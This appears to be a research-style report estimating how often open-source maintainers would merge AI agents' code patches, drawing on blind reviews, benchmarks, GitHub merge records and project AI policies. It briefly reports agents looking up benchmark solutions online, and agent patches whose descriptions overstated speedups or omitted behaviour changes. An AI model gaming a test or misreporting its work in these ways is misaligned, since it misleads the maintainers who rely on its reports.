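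The result also changes with small decisions about the data. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn's tasks alone, merge rates rose faster than pass rates. When METR measured progress in time horizons, the difference in doubling time was so uncertain that it advises against taking it seriously.

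Even if the difference is real, it could arise without maintainers accepting a smaller share of passing patches. If they always accept 37%, every 10 points added to the pass rate add only 3.7 points to the merge rate, so the gap widens. A straight line through the five pass rates, plotted by model release date, rises by about 28 points a year. METR's unadjusted merge rates rose by 15.5 points a year less, or 12 to 13 points, which is about 45% of the rise in the pass rate. By this calculation, the acceptance rate was steady or rising slightly, and multiplying the pass rate by a constant is a sensible way to forecast the merge rate.

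Some readers of the study concluded, more pessimistically, that merge rates did not improve at all after early 2025. They relied on a standard check that fits a curve to four of the five models, predicts the merge rate of the fifth, and repeats this for each model. The typical error was 10 points with a flat line and about 11 with a rising one. If they are right, test scores rose in 2025 without a larger share of patches becoming mergeable.

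Five models are too few to show this. With 95 tasks per model, a merge rate near 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points. A rise of 12 or 13 points a year would add only 7 or 8 points in the seven months between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so chance could easily hide it. A flat line also came out ahead in the check when all five models were included, even though METR saw a large increase in accepted patches between the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the next model. Because the check missed that increase, the clearest in the data, it is poor evidence that there was no smaller one.

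The choice of models also matters, because three of the five belong to Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line and the newest dates from September 2025. Many programmers noticed a jump in quality with the larger Anthropic models released over the next few months, which the study does not cover. Their impressions are weaker evidence than a blind review, but a plateau across four models released within seven months is little evidence about 2026.

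### Objections to the reviews

METR's agents submitted one patch and got no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR acknowledges this and says that its results do not compare models with people under equal conditions or reveal a fundamental limit on what models can do. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults in style and code quality. This objection weakens the study as a measure of how useful agents are, but not as evidence for the running forecast, which is about the first patch.

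The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, because METR could not keep those checks running on old versions of the code. METR instead told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. In a working project, a formatting check would often catch an untidy patch before a person saw it, and the agent could then fix the patch. Some of the rejections for style might therefore not happen.

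The projects had also fixed these issues long ago, and METR concedes that a maintainer might have recognised a human patch from the project's own code. If so, the maintainer was probably more likely to accept it. The baseline for unfamiliar code would then be below 68%, and the adjusted rates for models would be too low.

Each maintainer saw the same issue several times, with patches from different models, and might have become stricter or more lenient. METR compared earlier and later reviews and found no sign of either. That comparison covers 329 decisions on passing patches, 17 more than the 265 from models and 47 from people combined, and METR does not explain the difference. Epoch AI also used a simple scaffold, and its scores tend to be lower than those the companies report. METR guesses that a better scaffold would raise pass rates and merge rates by about the same amount.

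Two other choices favoured the models. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, and it removed leftover debugging files by hand. In the August study, all four passing patches had inadequate tests. A maintainer who insisted on tests would have accepted fewer than 21%.

METR's work on patch review grew out of a trial of developer speed, published in July 2025, from which it took the 18 issues it used in its August 2025 study. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to save them 24% of their time. This was surprising because the best models of early 2025 seemed able to resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR considers it slightly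 less surprising now that maintainers have rejected so many patches that pass the tests. In February 2026, METR updated its findings with data from a larger trial. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR called the new data unreliable because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, and it thought the real gain was probably larger.

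### FrontierCode

When maintainers review patches themselves, they have to repeat the work for every new model. For FrontierCode, Cognition had maintainers write down their standards once, so that software could apply them to any number of patches. According to Lu and colleagues, more than 20 developers from 36 open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks.

The maintainers divided their criteria into *blockers*, which would stop them from merging a patch, and lesser criteria such as readability. A patch passes if it meets every blocker. Its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets, or zero if it misses any blocker, so the average score cannot exceed the share of patches that pass.

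Some of the checks address weaknesses of SWE-bench. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. It can reject a patch for changing files unnecessarily. A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, so a good patch does not fail just because its function names differ. Another model checks style against the maintainer's written instructions.

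In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June 2026, consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

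Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores imply about 87% on the 50 easiest. If Cognition ranked the tasks by how models performed on them, the ranking would explain part of that gap. Even so, a mid-2026 model could apparently meet maintainers' written standards on most of the easier tasks, but it failed most of the harder ones from the same projects.

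FrontierCode also provides evidence on METR's suggestion that better prompting would fix many of the faults. Its prompts include each project's guidelines for tests, formatting and style, which METR's agents did not receive. The best model still scored below 14% on the hardest tasks, so instructions alone are evidently not enough for those.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 gives zero to any run that looked up the solution on the internet. Version 2.0, which Cognition released on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some of the new criteria test thoroughness, for example whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also finds the same bug nearby. The table gives the scores for the three models that did best on version 1.1.

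| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |

OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Sol came within half a point of Astra on version 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost per task. Companies have also begun to compete on the qualities that maintainers look for. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "cleaner code style".

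Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark because it sells Devin and, according to its research page, trains its own models for software engineering. A benchmark on which every model falls short supports its argument that good code requires more than a strong general model. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Lu and colleagues cite an 81% reduction in grading errors, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro and in another as fewer errors of every kind than other leading benchmarks.

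However, Cognition's own model dropped from third place to sixth of eight when version 2.0 replaced 1.1, which would be surprising if the benchmark had been built to favor it. The scores are good evidence of which models write cleaner patches, but poor evidence of the acceptance rate, because the blockers cover correctness as well as quality and a single score mixes the two. Forecasters also can't compare the scores with METR's 21%, which comes from much smaller tasks and from maintainers' own decisions.

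### How the running forecast turned out

The most recent model whose patches METR's maintainers reviewed was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released three months before the forecast's deadline. It passed the hidden tests on 63 of 95 tasks (66%). METR puts unadjusted merge rates at roughly a third to a half of pass rates, so maintainers would have merged between 22% and 33% of its first patches.

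Two corrections raise this rate a little. First, the running forecast covers only issues that developers estimated would take up to an hour, about 91% of the benchmark. If maintainers accepted none of the patches for longer tasks, the rate on the short ones was 24% to 36%. Second, the best public agent at the end of 2025 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Epoch AI's scaffold. If maintainers had accepted the same share of the best agent's passing patches, the rate on short tasks would have been 30% to 44%.

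METR, however, made two allowances that favoured the models, which is a reason to lower the estimate because the forecast allows no edits. Nobody has measured how much these allowances raised the results. A fair estimate is about 30%, though anything from 22% to 44% is possible.

The forecaster predicted 44%, with a range of 20% to 65%. The central estimate was about 14 points too high, but the result fell inside the range. If there had been a yes-or-no market on whether maintainers would merge more than half of the patches, it should have resolved NO.

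The verdict depends on using the unadjusted 30%, which reflects the maintainers' actual decisions. Dividing it by METR's baseline of 0.68 gives 44%, exactly what the forecaster predicted, but that figure compares models with the people whose patches the projects had already accepted. The question was what maintainers would merge, so the unadjusted figure is the right one.

Most of the error came from the guess that maintainers' acceptance rate would be 50%. Correcting only the pass rate, from 87% to 80.9%, would have lowered the forecast by just three points, to about 41%. Replacing only the acceptance guess with the 37% that METR's figures imply would have lowered it to about 33%.

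## Acceptance records from real projects

Based on METR's blind reviews, maintainers would have merged about 30% of the best agent's first patches at the end of 2025. Real projects have merged much larger shares, often 60% or 70%. Both figures can be right because a project's merge rate covers only patches that somebody chose to submit, including some that people corrected before merging them. The person who asked for the patch also often decides whether to merge it.

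### Field trials up to the end of 2024

Maintainers merged a few patches from a repair bot before language models could write them, but the bot rarely produced one. Repairnator, built by researchers in France and Sweden, monitored open-source Java projects for test failures and tried to fix them before a person did. In 2017 it examined 11,523 failures in 1,609 projects and produced patches for 15 bugs, or about one for every 770 failures. Its developers thought none of these patches was both good enough and early enough to compete with a human fix. In the first half of 2018 the bot submitted patches under an invented human name, and maintainers merged five.

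In early 2024 Meta described TestGen-LLM, a system in which a language model adds tests to existing test files. Engineers working on Instagram and Facebook accepted 73% of its recommendations, but they saw a new test only if it compiled, passed reliably and covered code that the existing tests missed. In a separate trial at Instagram, only 25% of the tests the model wrote met these conditions. Combining the two trials suggests that engineers would have accepted about 18% of the tests the model wrote (0.25 × 0.73). A test is also easier to accept than a repair, because it doesn't change what the product does.

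Google reported in January 2024 that its Gemini model had fixed 15% of a large set of bugs found during testing by sanitizers, which are tools that catch memory errors and similar faults while a program runs. This came to hundreds of patches. Such a bug comes with a test that reproduces it and a record of where the program failed, which is much more than most issues provide. A year later, Google published a study that compared bugs reported by machines with bugs reported by people. Its researchers gave an agent 20 attempts at each of 178 bugs from the company's own code. The agent produced a patch that passed the tests for 73% of the machine-reported bugs but only 26% of the human-reported ones. The researchers found a patch equivalent to the human fix for 43% of the machine-reported bugs and 18% of the human-reported ones.

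The first independent user trial of Devin came out at almost the same time, on 8 January 2025. Answer.AI, a small research lab, had used the agent for about a month in late 2024. Devin completed 3 of 20 tasks and failed 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. In one failure, it spent more than a day trying to deploy several programs in a way that the hosting service did not support. With only 20 tasks, the 15% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 36%. Many of the tasks were also broader than a small repair, and some involved building a new program or researching a question.

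A forecaster on 31 December 2024 had only the results from Repairnator, TestGen-LLM and the sanitizer bugs. Their success rates ranged from well under 1% to 73%, depending mostly on whether the rate was calculated over all the bugs or only over the suggestions that had survived filtering. These results could not narrow the running forecast's range of 20% to 65%. Answer.AI's results would have been a reason to lower the central estimate of 44%, but they came out eight days later.

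### A company's share of AI-written code

A much better-known figure came from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. This figure measures how much of the code that ends up in the software was written by AI. It is not an acceptance record, because it leaves out the suggestions that engineers turned down.

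Much of this text comes from code completion, where engineers ignore most suggestions. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) cites acceptance rates of 21% and 22% for completions. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions of 40 characters each, and a programmer accepts 220 of them, adding 8,800 characters. If the programmer types another 26,400 by hand, AI has written 25% of the code, although the programmer rejected 78% of its suggestions. If the programmer types only 8,800 by hand, the AI share doubles to 50%, while the acceptance rate is still 22%.

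A company could also reach either share without a model ever finishing a whole patch. The 25% is therefore evidence that engineers found the tool useful, but a forecaster can't multiply it into the running forecast or compare it with that forecast.

### Merge rates since 2025

Acceptance counts for whole patches became available in 2025, when several companies released agents that open pull requests on GitHub. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined 8,106 bug fixes that five agents submitted to projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Maintainers merged 65.0% of them, closed 26.1% without merging and left 8.9% open.

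| Agent | Fixes submitted | Merged, of all | Merged, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 4,338 | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| Cursor | 411 | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Claude Code | 115 | 57.4% | 72.5% |
| Devin | 1,249 | 42.9% | 44.3% |
| Copilot | 1,993 | 42.4% | 54.2% |
| All | 8,106 | 65.0% | 71.4% |

Alam and colleagues report acceptance rates ranging from 81.6% for Codex to 42.9% for Devin, although Copilot's rate is slightly lower than Devin's in their own table. More than a fifth of Copilot's pull requests were still open, and excluding open pull requests puts Copilot ten percentage points ahead of Devin.

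More than half of the fixes came from Codex, so the overall 65% mostly reflects one agent. The other four together had a merge rate of 46%. A forecaster who applied the 65% to agents in general would be assuming that the mix of agents and the way people use them would stay the same the next year.

Maintainers also closed many pull requests for reasons that had little to do with the code. Alam and colleagues read 326 of the closed pull requests. In 22%, another pull request had already fixed the bug, 9% had been inactive for too long, and 8% addressed issues that had become unimportant or obsolete. Failed tests accounted for 18% and incorrect or incomplete fixes for 15%. Together with failed builds and deployments, these technical failures made up 39%. Maintainers rejected another 5% after a full review.

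### Agents compared with people

An agent's merge rate is hard to interpret without the rate for people doing similar work. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, Peng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests from agents and people that were intended to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of those from agents and 65% of those from people. The comparison includes only about 80 human pull requests, so chance alone could produce a gap of eight points. The two groups also came from different sets of projects, with a minimum of 100 stars for agents and 500 for people.

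*Merged, Not Measured*, the September 2026 study of agents' performance fixes, avoids the second problem by comparing agents and people within the same projects. The researchers collected pull requests of every kind opened in five projects between January and June 2025. The projects merged 41% of the 1,059 pull requests from agents and 80% of the 953 from people.

Much of the gap between the human and agent merge rates comes from people merging their own work, rather than from a difference in quality. Somebody other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the humans'. Once another person had approved a pull request, projects merged 95% of the agents' and 96% of the humans'. Without such approval, they merged only 12% of the agents' and 61% of the humans'. A trusted programmer can often merge a routine change without waiting for a colleague, while these agents usually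 had to wait for somebody.

Other people approved 53% of the human pull requests but only 35% of the agents', and programmers often merged their own changes after getting that approval. The similar figures of 39% and 35% therefore don't show that agents write equally good code. But the human merge rate of 80% is a poor standard for judging an agent, because more than a third of the merged human changes had no approval from anyone else.

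### The person who asked for the patch

Agents' merge rates include the same kind of self-approval when an agent opens pull requests from the account of the person running it, as Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually do. *Merged, Not Measured* covers 1,105 performance fixes that projects had either merged or closed. The person running the agent had merged 81% of Codex's merged fixes, 95% of Cursor's and 84% of Claude Code's. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from their own accounts, so somebody else always has to merge them.

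Together, the agents that use a person's account had 68% of their fixes merged, compared with 46% for agents with their own accounts. Self-merging is probably one reason for the gap, but it can't be the only one. Cursor had the highest share of self-merged fixes, yet projects merged only 42% of its fixes overall.

Of the 306 fixes that people merged from agents they were running themselves, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comments. In one case, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays sound recordings, merged a 19-line patch from Codex after four minutes. The patch was supposed to save frequency data so that the program would not recalculate it when the user zoomed. It checked whether the saved data matched the recording but never recorded which recording the data belonged to, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

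Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, sampled almost 112,000 pull requests from the summer of 2025 and found that half of Codex's merged pull requests were merged within 30 seconds. They suggest that people may have read the code in a chat window before opening the pull request, so a fast merge does not necessarily mean that nobody reviewed the code. Three quarters of the pull requests from Codex were in projects with no stars, compared with about 40% of those from people. Many of these are probably personal projects in which the owner asks for the change, reads it and merges it. The owner's judgement is evidence that the patch was useful, but it is little evidence of whether a maintainer of a large project would accept a stranger's patch.

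Even when somebody else decides whether to merge a patch, the project's record of merging agent pull requests predicts the outcome better than most features of the patch. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the new performance fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. The researchers found no difference in the kind of inefficiency that merged and rejected fixes addressed.

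Merge decisions still partly reflect the code itself. The researchers showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and removed all signs of the outcome. They asked the model which fix it would merge, and in 33 pairs it chose the one the project had merged. It tended to choose patches that replaced existing code over ones that added new caches, options or helper functions. Across the whole study, deletions also made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes (26%) than in rejected ones (15%).

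### Corrections and attempts that nobody counts

A merged pull request may also be quite different from the agent's first patch. Nearly half of the merged Claude Code pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues followed needed changes before merging. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* examines 60 pull requests, half of them merged. In all 30 merged ones, a reviewer gave specific feedback and the agent revised the code. The sample was small and only partly random, so it does not show that every merge needs this kind of revision, but merge rates do include patches that the running forecast would count as failures.

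Acceptance records can also leave out failed attempts. According to Popescu and colleagues, Copilot can open a draft pull request on its own, while Codex opens one only after a person approves. If a programmer asks Codex for four patches, deletes three and submits the fourth, GitHub shows one pull request and one success. With Copilot, more of the bad attempts remain visible as closed pull requests. This difference alone could give Codex a much higher acceptance rate even if the two agents wrote equally good code.

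A deployment at Meta shows how much filtering can happen before review. Maddila and colleagues built an agent, based on Meta's Llama models, that repairs failing tests. Before an engineer saw a patch, three checks had to succeed:

1. The test that had failed now passed.
2. A second language model, acting as a judge, considered the patch acceptable.
3. Meta's automatic build and test system found no problem elsewhere in the code.

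From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches that had passed all three checks. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and accepted 405, which is 31.5% of those reviewed and 25.5% of those published.

In a trial, the judge rejected 83 patches, and engineers agreed with 72 of those rejections. But the precision and recall figures that Maddila and colleagues report imply that it also passed 161 patches, of which only 46 (29%) were acceptable. (Their table appears to swap the labels for acceptable and unacceptable patches, since the figures match the counts in the text only if the labels are reversed.) The low acceptance rate of 25.5% to 31.5% is therefore about what we would expect with this judge.

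The paper doesn't give the number of failing tests the agent worked on in production. In a benchmark of 123 real failures, the agent made the tests pass 42.3% of the time. If production failures were similar, engineers accepted a fix for at most about 11% of them (0.423 × 0.255), and fewer if the judge discarded many of the passing patches.

Some rejections had nothing to do with bad code. In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. Another 19 described partly correct patches that gave the engineer a useful start, and some of these would have counted as successes under a rule that allowed edits. Meta's figure is closer to the running forecast's standard than the GitHub rates are, because the agent worked without a person choosing its best attempts. But it covers only failing tests in the company's own code,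 and the model was weaker than the best public ones of the time.

### A patch for the Linux kernel

A prominent patch merged in 2025 shows how much acceptance can depend on who submits the code. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) describes a talk by Sasha Levin, an experienced developer of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Levin had submitted a patch that a language model had written entirely, including its description, and maintainers merged it for version 6.15. The patch replaced a hand-built lookup table with the kernel's standard version, and Levin reviewed and tested it.

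The old code gave the table's size as 128 entries, but the standard version needs the size expressed as an exponent of two, and the model correctly changed 128 to 7. Levin considered this a good example of the small, well-defined jobs that models can do, but said they could not yet write a whole device driver.

After the article appeared, a reader noticed a mistake. The model had dropped the old code's `__read_mostly` marker without mentioning it, even though the kernel has a version of the standard table that keeps it. The marker tells the compiler to store the table alongside other data that rarely changes, which can make the program slightly faster.

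The maintainer who had accepted the patch explained in a comment (nevets, 2025, in *ReviewGPT*) that they had missed the change because they thought Levin had written the code and would have mentioned removing the marker. In another comment under the article, the maintainer wrote that they would have examined the patch more closely if they had known a model wrote it. Levin, who had also written the kernel's standard table, missed the change too.

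The mistake was minor and may not have slowed anything down. But the maintainer's account shows that the patch was merged partly because the maintainer trusted Levin, for reasons unrelated to the model's work. METR's maintainers could not rely on a submitter's reputation. A single merged patch also doesn't give an acceptance rate, since Levin did not say how many other patches from the model had been too poor to submit.

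### Merged fixes that brought no gain

A merge shows that somebody accepted a patch, but not that the patch did its job. Performance fixes allow an unusually direct check, because anyone can time the software before and after the change. *Merged, Not Measured* did this for 30 merged fixes, using three workload sizes and running each version 12 times at each size.

On the largest workload, 18 of the 30 fixes gave the speedup stated in their descriptions. Another 3 made the software faster, but by less than stated. Six others improved the speed by less than 5%, if at all, and the last 3 were slower than the code they replaced.

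Whether a patch made code faster could depend on the workload. One patch to a Java library replaced a linear search with a binary search, which requires a sorted list. The new search was 4.8 times as fast with 600 items but 9% slower with the four items in the patch's own test. It could also miss an item if the items had been added in descending order, a bug the project later fixed.

The researchers generated extra tests for the changed lines and found that 14 of the 30 merged fixes changed the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. In 10 of those, the new code failed or gave a different result on ordinary input that the old code had handled. One patch changed how a program checks permissions, so that a failed check on a junior role could cancel a permission the role should have inherited.

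The tests that came with the fixes would seldom have exposed any of this. In 17 of the 28 cases where the comparison was possible, they also passed on the old code, so passing them did not show that the fix had done anything.

The 30 fixes are not a random sample, because the researchers chose merged fixes that changed a test and that they could build and run without a network, a database or special hardware. Even in a random sample of this size, the share that brought no gain, 30%, would be imprecise, with a plausible range of 17% to 48%. The figure is also specific to performance fixes, which can look convincing and do nothing. An ordinary bug usually has a visible symptom, which makes it easier to tell whether a fix worked.

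The researchers also re-ran 23 fixes that projects had rejected, and reproduced the claimed improvement in only 6. The merged and rejected fixes went through different tests, and all of the rejected ones had claimed a measured improvement, while most of the merged ones had given no number. The result therefore does not show that maintainers are good at picking out the fixes that work.

Static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it, raises similar doubts about merged Python code. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, studied 438 attempts by agents to tidy existing code. Projects merged 322 of them (73.5%). At least 129 of those merged added new warnings from the code checker Pylint, and 27 added new security warnings. Most of these warnings were about long lines or risky habits rather than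 serious vulnerabilities, and some of the same patches removed older warnings. Maintainers may have seen the new warnings and reasonably decided that they did not matter, but the merges alone can't show whether this happened.

### How long merged code lasts

If merging is too lenient a test, what later happens to the code might be a stricter one. Rahman and colleagues found that by the end of 2025 developers had changed or deleted about a quarter of the lines from AI assistants. Popescu and colleagues looked at a much shorter period, using 1,560 commits (saved sets of changes) from merged pull requests by each of five agents and the same number from people. They checked how many of the added lines were still there after three days, one week and three weeks.

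After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact. The share was lower for every agent at every interval. The differences were statistically clear but small, with Cliff's delta between −0.05 and −0.14. This measure compares every agent commit with every human one, then takes the share of pairs in which the agent's commit lasted better and subtracts the share in which the human's did. Zero means no difference, and −1 means the human commit always lasted better.

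The share of commits that survive with every line intact also depends on their size. The median pull request changed 376 lines for Claude Code and about 60 for people. If each line independently had a 99.5% chance of surviving, all 60 lines would survive 74% of the time, but all 376 only 15% of the time. Size cannot explain the whole difference between agents and people, because Codex's changes were about as small as people's and its lines still survived less often.

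It is also unclear how much of the rewriting was due to poor code. Popescu and colleagues started from the agent's first commit in each pull request, so some of the later changes may have been ordinary corrections during review. They did not separate bug fixes from new features or changes of plan. Code can also survive because nobody uses it, which is a real possibility in projects with no stars. The study is reasonable evidence that people rework agents' code somewhat more often in the first weeks, but it can't show how many merges were mistakes.

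### From a merge rate to a forecast

A merge rate can still be useful if the forecaster corrects it to match the terms of the running forecast. The steps below start from the 8,106 bug fixes.

1. **Choose comparable patches.** The records should cover the right kind of work, and if possible leave the decision to somebody other than the agent's user. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, which also keeps more of their failures in view. Projects had merged 1,381 of their 3,242 fixes, or 43%.
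2. **Check the denominator.** Of those 3,242 fixes, 473 were still open. The forecast concerns what a maintainer would decide, so the forecaster leaves these out and is left with 1,381 merged and 1,388 closed, a rate of 50%.
3. **Remove rejections that had nothing to do with the code.** In the sample that Alam and colleagues read, technical failures and rejections after a full review made up 44% of the closed fixes. Applying that share leaves about 605 real rejections, and the rate rises to 1,381 / (1,381 + 605), or 70%.
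4. **Remove patches that needed edits.** Watanabe and colleagues' 54.9% is the best available figure for the share of merged pull requests that went in unchanged. Multiplying gives 0.70 × 0.549, or 38%.
5. **Repeat the calculation with the harshest reasonable assumption.** An abandoned pull request may hide a rejection that nobody bothered to write down. If every closed fix in step 3 was a real rejection, the result is 0.50 × 0.549, or 27%.

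The adjusted range is therefore 27% to 38%, compared with the 65% implied by the headline figure. It lies within the 22% to 44% range estimated from METR's blind reviews. Because the two estimates use almost entirely separate data, together they make a figure of about 30% more credible than either would alone.

The agreement is partly luck. The share of unedited merges comes from developers using Claude Code in early 2025, who could correct the agent's work before submitting it. Fixes from Copilot or Devin may have needed more changes. The running forecast also concerns large projects, which accept a smaller share of Copilot's work. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Copilot's acceptance rate for performance fixes was 61% in the least popular third of projects and 42% in the most popular third. On the other hand, the best agents at the end of 2025 were better than the ones that wrote most of these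 pull requests.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because Popescu and colleagues describe the 55% as a share of all the Claude Code pull requests, although it covers only the merged ones. Using it directly as the answer would overstate the rate by nine points before any other correction.

To forecast how many patches will work, one would have to multiply the predicted acceptance rate by the share of accepted patches that work. The researchers re-ran 30 merged performance fixes and found that 21 made the software measurably faster, which suggests a factor of about 0.7 for such fixes. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for ordinary bug fixes in the same projects.

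## How review capacity and project rules change acceptance

Suppose an open-source project receives 100 pull requests in a year, and its maintainers merge the 70 that are good enough. The next year people use agents to send it 400, of which 140 are good enough. If the maintainers merge all 140, the merge rate falls from 70% to 35%, while the number of merged pull requests doubles. A forecaster who saw only the two rates might conclude that models had got worse, when they might have improved while attracting more careless users.

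The merge rate also depends on how many submissions the maintainers have time to review. They used to do about 1.4 reviews for each patch they merged and now do 2.9. If they have time for only 200 reviews and pick submissions at random, they will merge about 70, as they did the year before. The merge rate will then be 17.5%, rather than the 35% it would be if they reviewed every submission, even though the code is the same.

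A project can also change its merge rate by adopting rules that let it refuse some submissions without reading them. Many projects adopted such rules in 2026, after the running forecast's deadline.

### More submissions and longer reviews

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. GitHub does not give the number submitted, so these figures don't show how the merge rate changed. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) cites a study of 294 projects in which submissions rose in 2025 while merge rates fell, especially for one-time contributors.

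In October 2026 the Linux Foundation published a survey of open-source contributors and maintainers. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports that respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were *AI slop*, meaning low-quality work generated with AI. The estimate was 31% for projects with more than 50 contributors. On large projects, 64% of maintainers said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. These maintainers now worry more about burnout than about code quality.

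The survey had only 234 respondents, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, and the percentages are their impressions rather than counts. The percentages also aren't a failure rate for AI-assisted patches, which depends on how many pull requests involved AI. About 31% of AI-assisted pull requests would be slop if 80% of all pull requests involved AI, and about 63% if 40% did.

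In the same survey, 61% of contributors said they checked AI-assisted code line by line and tested it fully, and only 5% said they did little or no review. Both sides could be right if a few careless people submit many changes, or if careless people seldom answer surveys.

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests with a title or label such as "slop" or "ai spam", and found 1,786 in 76 projects. Maintainers had flagged at most five of the pull requests opened in any month up to August 2025, but 50 of those opened in October 2025 and 342 of those opened in May 2026. Transformers, a library for running AI models, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, together account for 42% of the total.

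The count is a lower bound because many maintainers reject bad patches without calling them slop. Some of the rise may come from the word "slop" becoming fashionable.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged patches (0.6%) and typically closed the others within about six hours. A maintainer would rarely put this label on a good patch, so the 0.6% is not an acceptance rate for AI-written patches in general. The flagged patches had a median of 37 changed lines, which is not unusually large, so size alone would not distinguish them from the small repairs in the running forecast.

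Maintainers' reasons for flagging or closing these pull requests concerned both the quality of the patches and their origin. They wrote that the changes made no sense in 122 cases, that they were pointless in 92 and that the fix was incorrect in 64. In 141 cases they cited a breach of the project's AI policy, and in 117 they said only that the pull request looked machine-written. They gave no reason in another 439. It is therefore impossible to tell how many of these patches were good enough to merge.

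Some maintainers have changed whose work they read first. Andrew Lamb helps maintain DataFusion, a program for querying data. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb describes contributors who submit more than ten pull requests in a day and answer review comments within minutes with what looks like unedited AI text. Lamb used to give newcomers priority, partly because teaching them would benefit the community later. Lamb now plans to concentrate on people who use the software, so the same patch has a better chance of being accepted if it comes from a known user.

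Another maintainer, Neil (2026), suspects in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that many contributors mainly want a GitHub record to show employers, but admits that this is a cynical guess. If it is right, submissions could keep growing even where projects don't need them.

### What projects allow

Most written policies on AI permit its use. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 35% of projects had a policy permitting AI and 10% banned it, so bans made up 22% of the existing policies. The other projects had no policy, though some planned one.

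When projects permit AI contributions, the conditions they attach matter more for an agent that works alone. Hora and colleagues found that 67.3% of policies require close human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. An agent's patch could be correct and still break the first rule if the person submitting it had never read it.

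The Zig programming language project has one of the strictest bans, forbidding the use of language models for issues, pull requests and comments. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, Cro (2026) explains that Zig's developers review a newcomer's patch mainly to help that person become a trusted contributor. Reviewing a model's patch does not achieve this, even if the patch is flawless.

The ban also keeps some code from reaching a reviewer. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, uses its own modified copy of Zig. Willison (2026) recounts that Bun's developers made Bun compile four times as fast but, because of the ban, did not plan to submit the change to Zig. A Zig contributor replied that the project would have declined the change anyway because of its consequences for the language. Since nobody submitted the change, no merge rate includes it.

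The Linux kernel instead makes the human submitter responsible for AI-generated code. Its *AI Coding Assistants* requires the submitter to review all of that code and personally sign off on the patch. AI agents may not sign off. An "Assisted-by" line discloses the AI's help. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a meeting of maintainers in late 2025. At that meeting, Sasha Levin, whose model-written patch had lost a marker without anyone noticing, pushed for an agreed policy.

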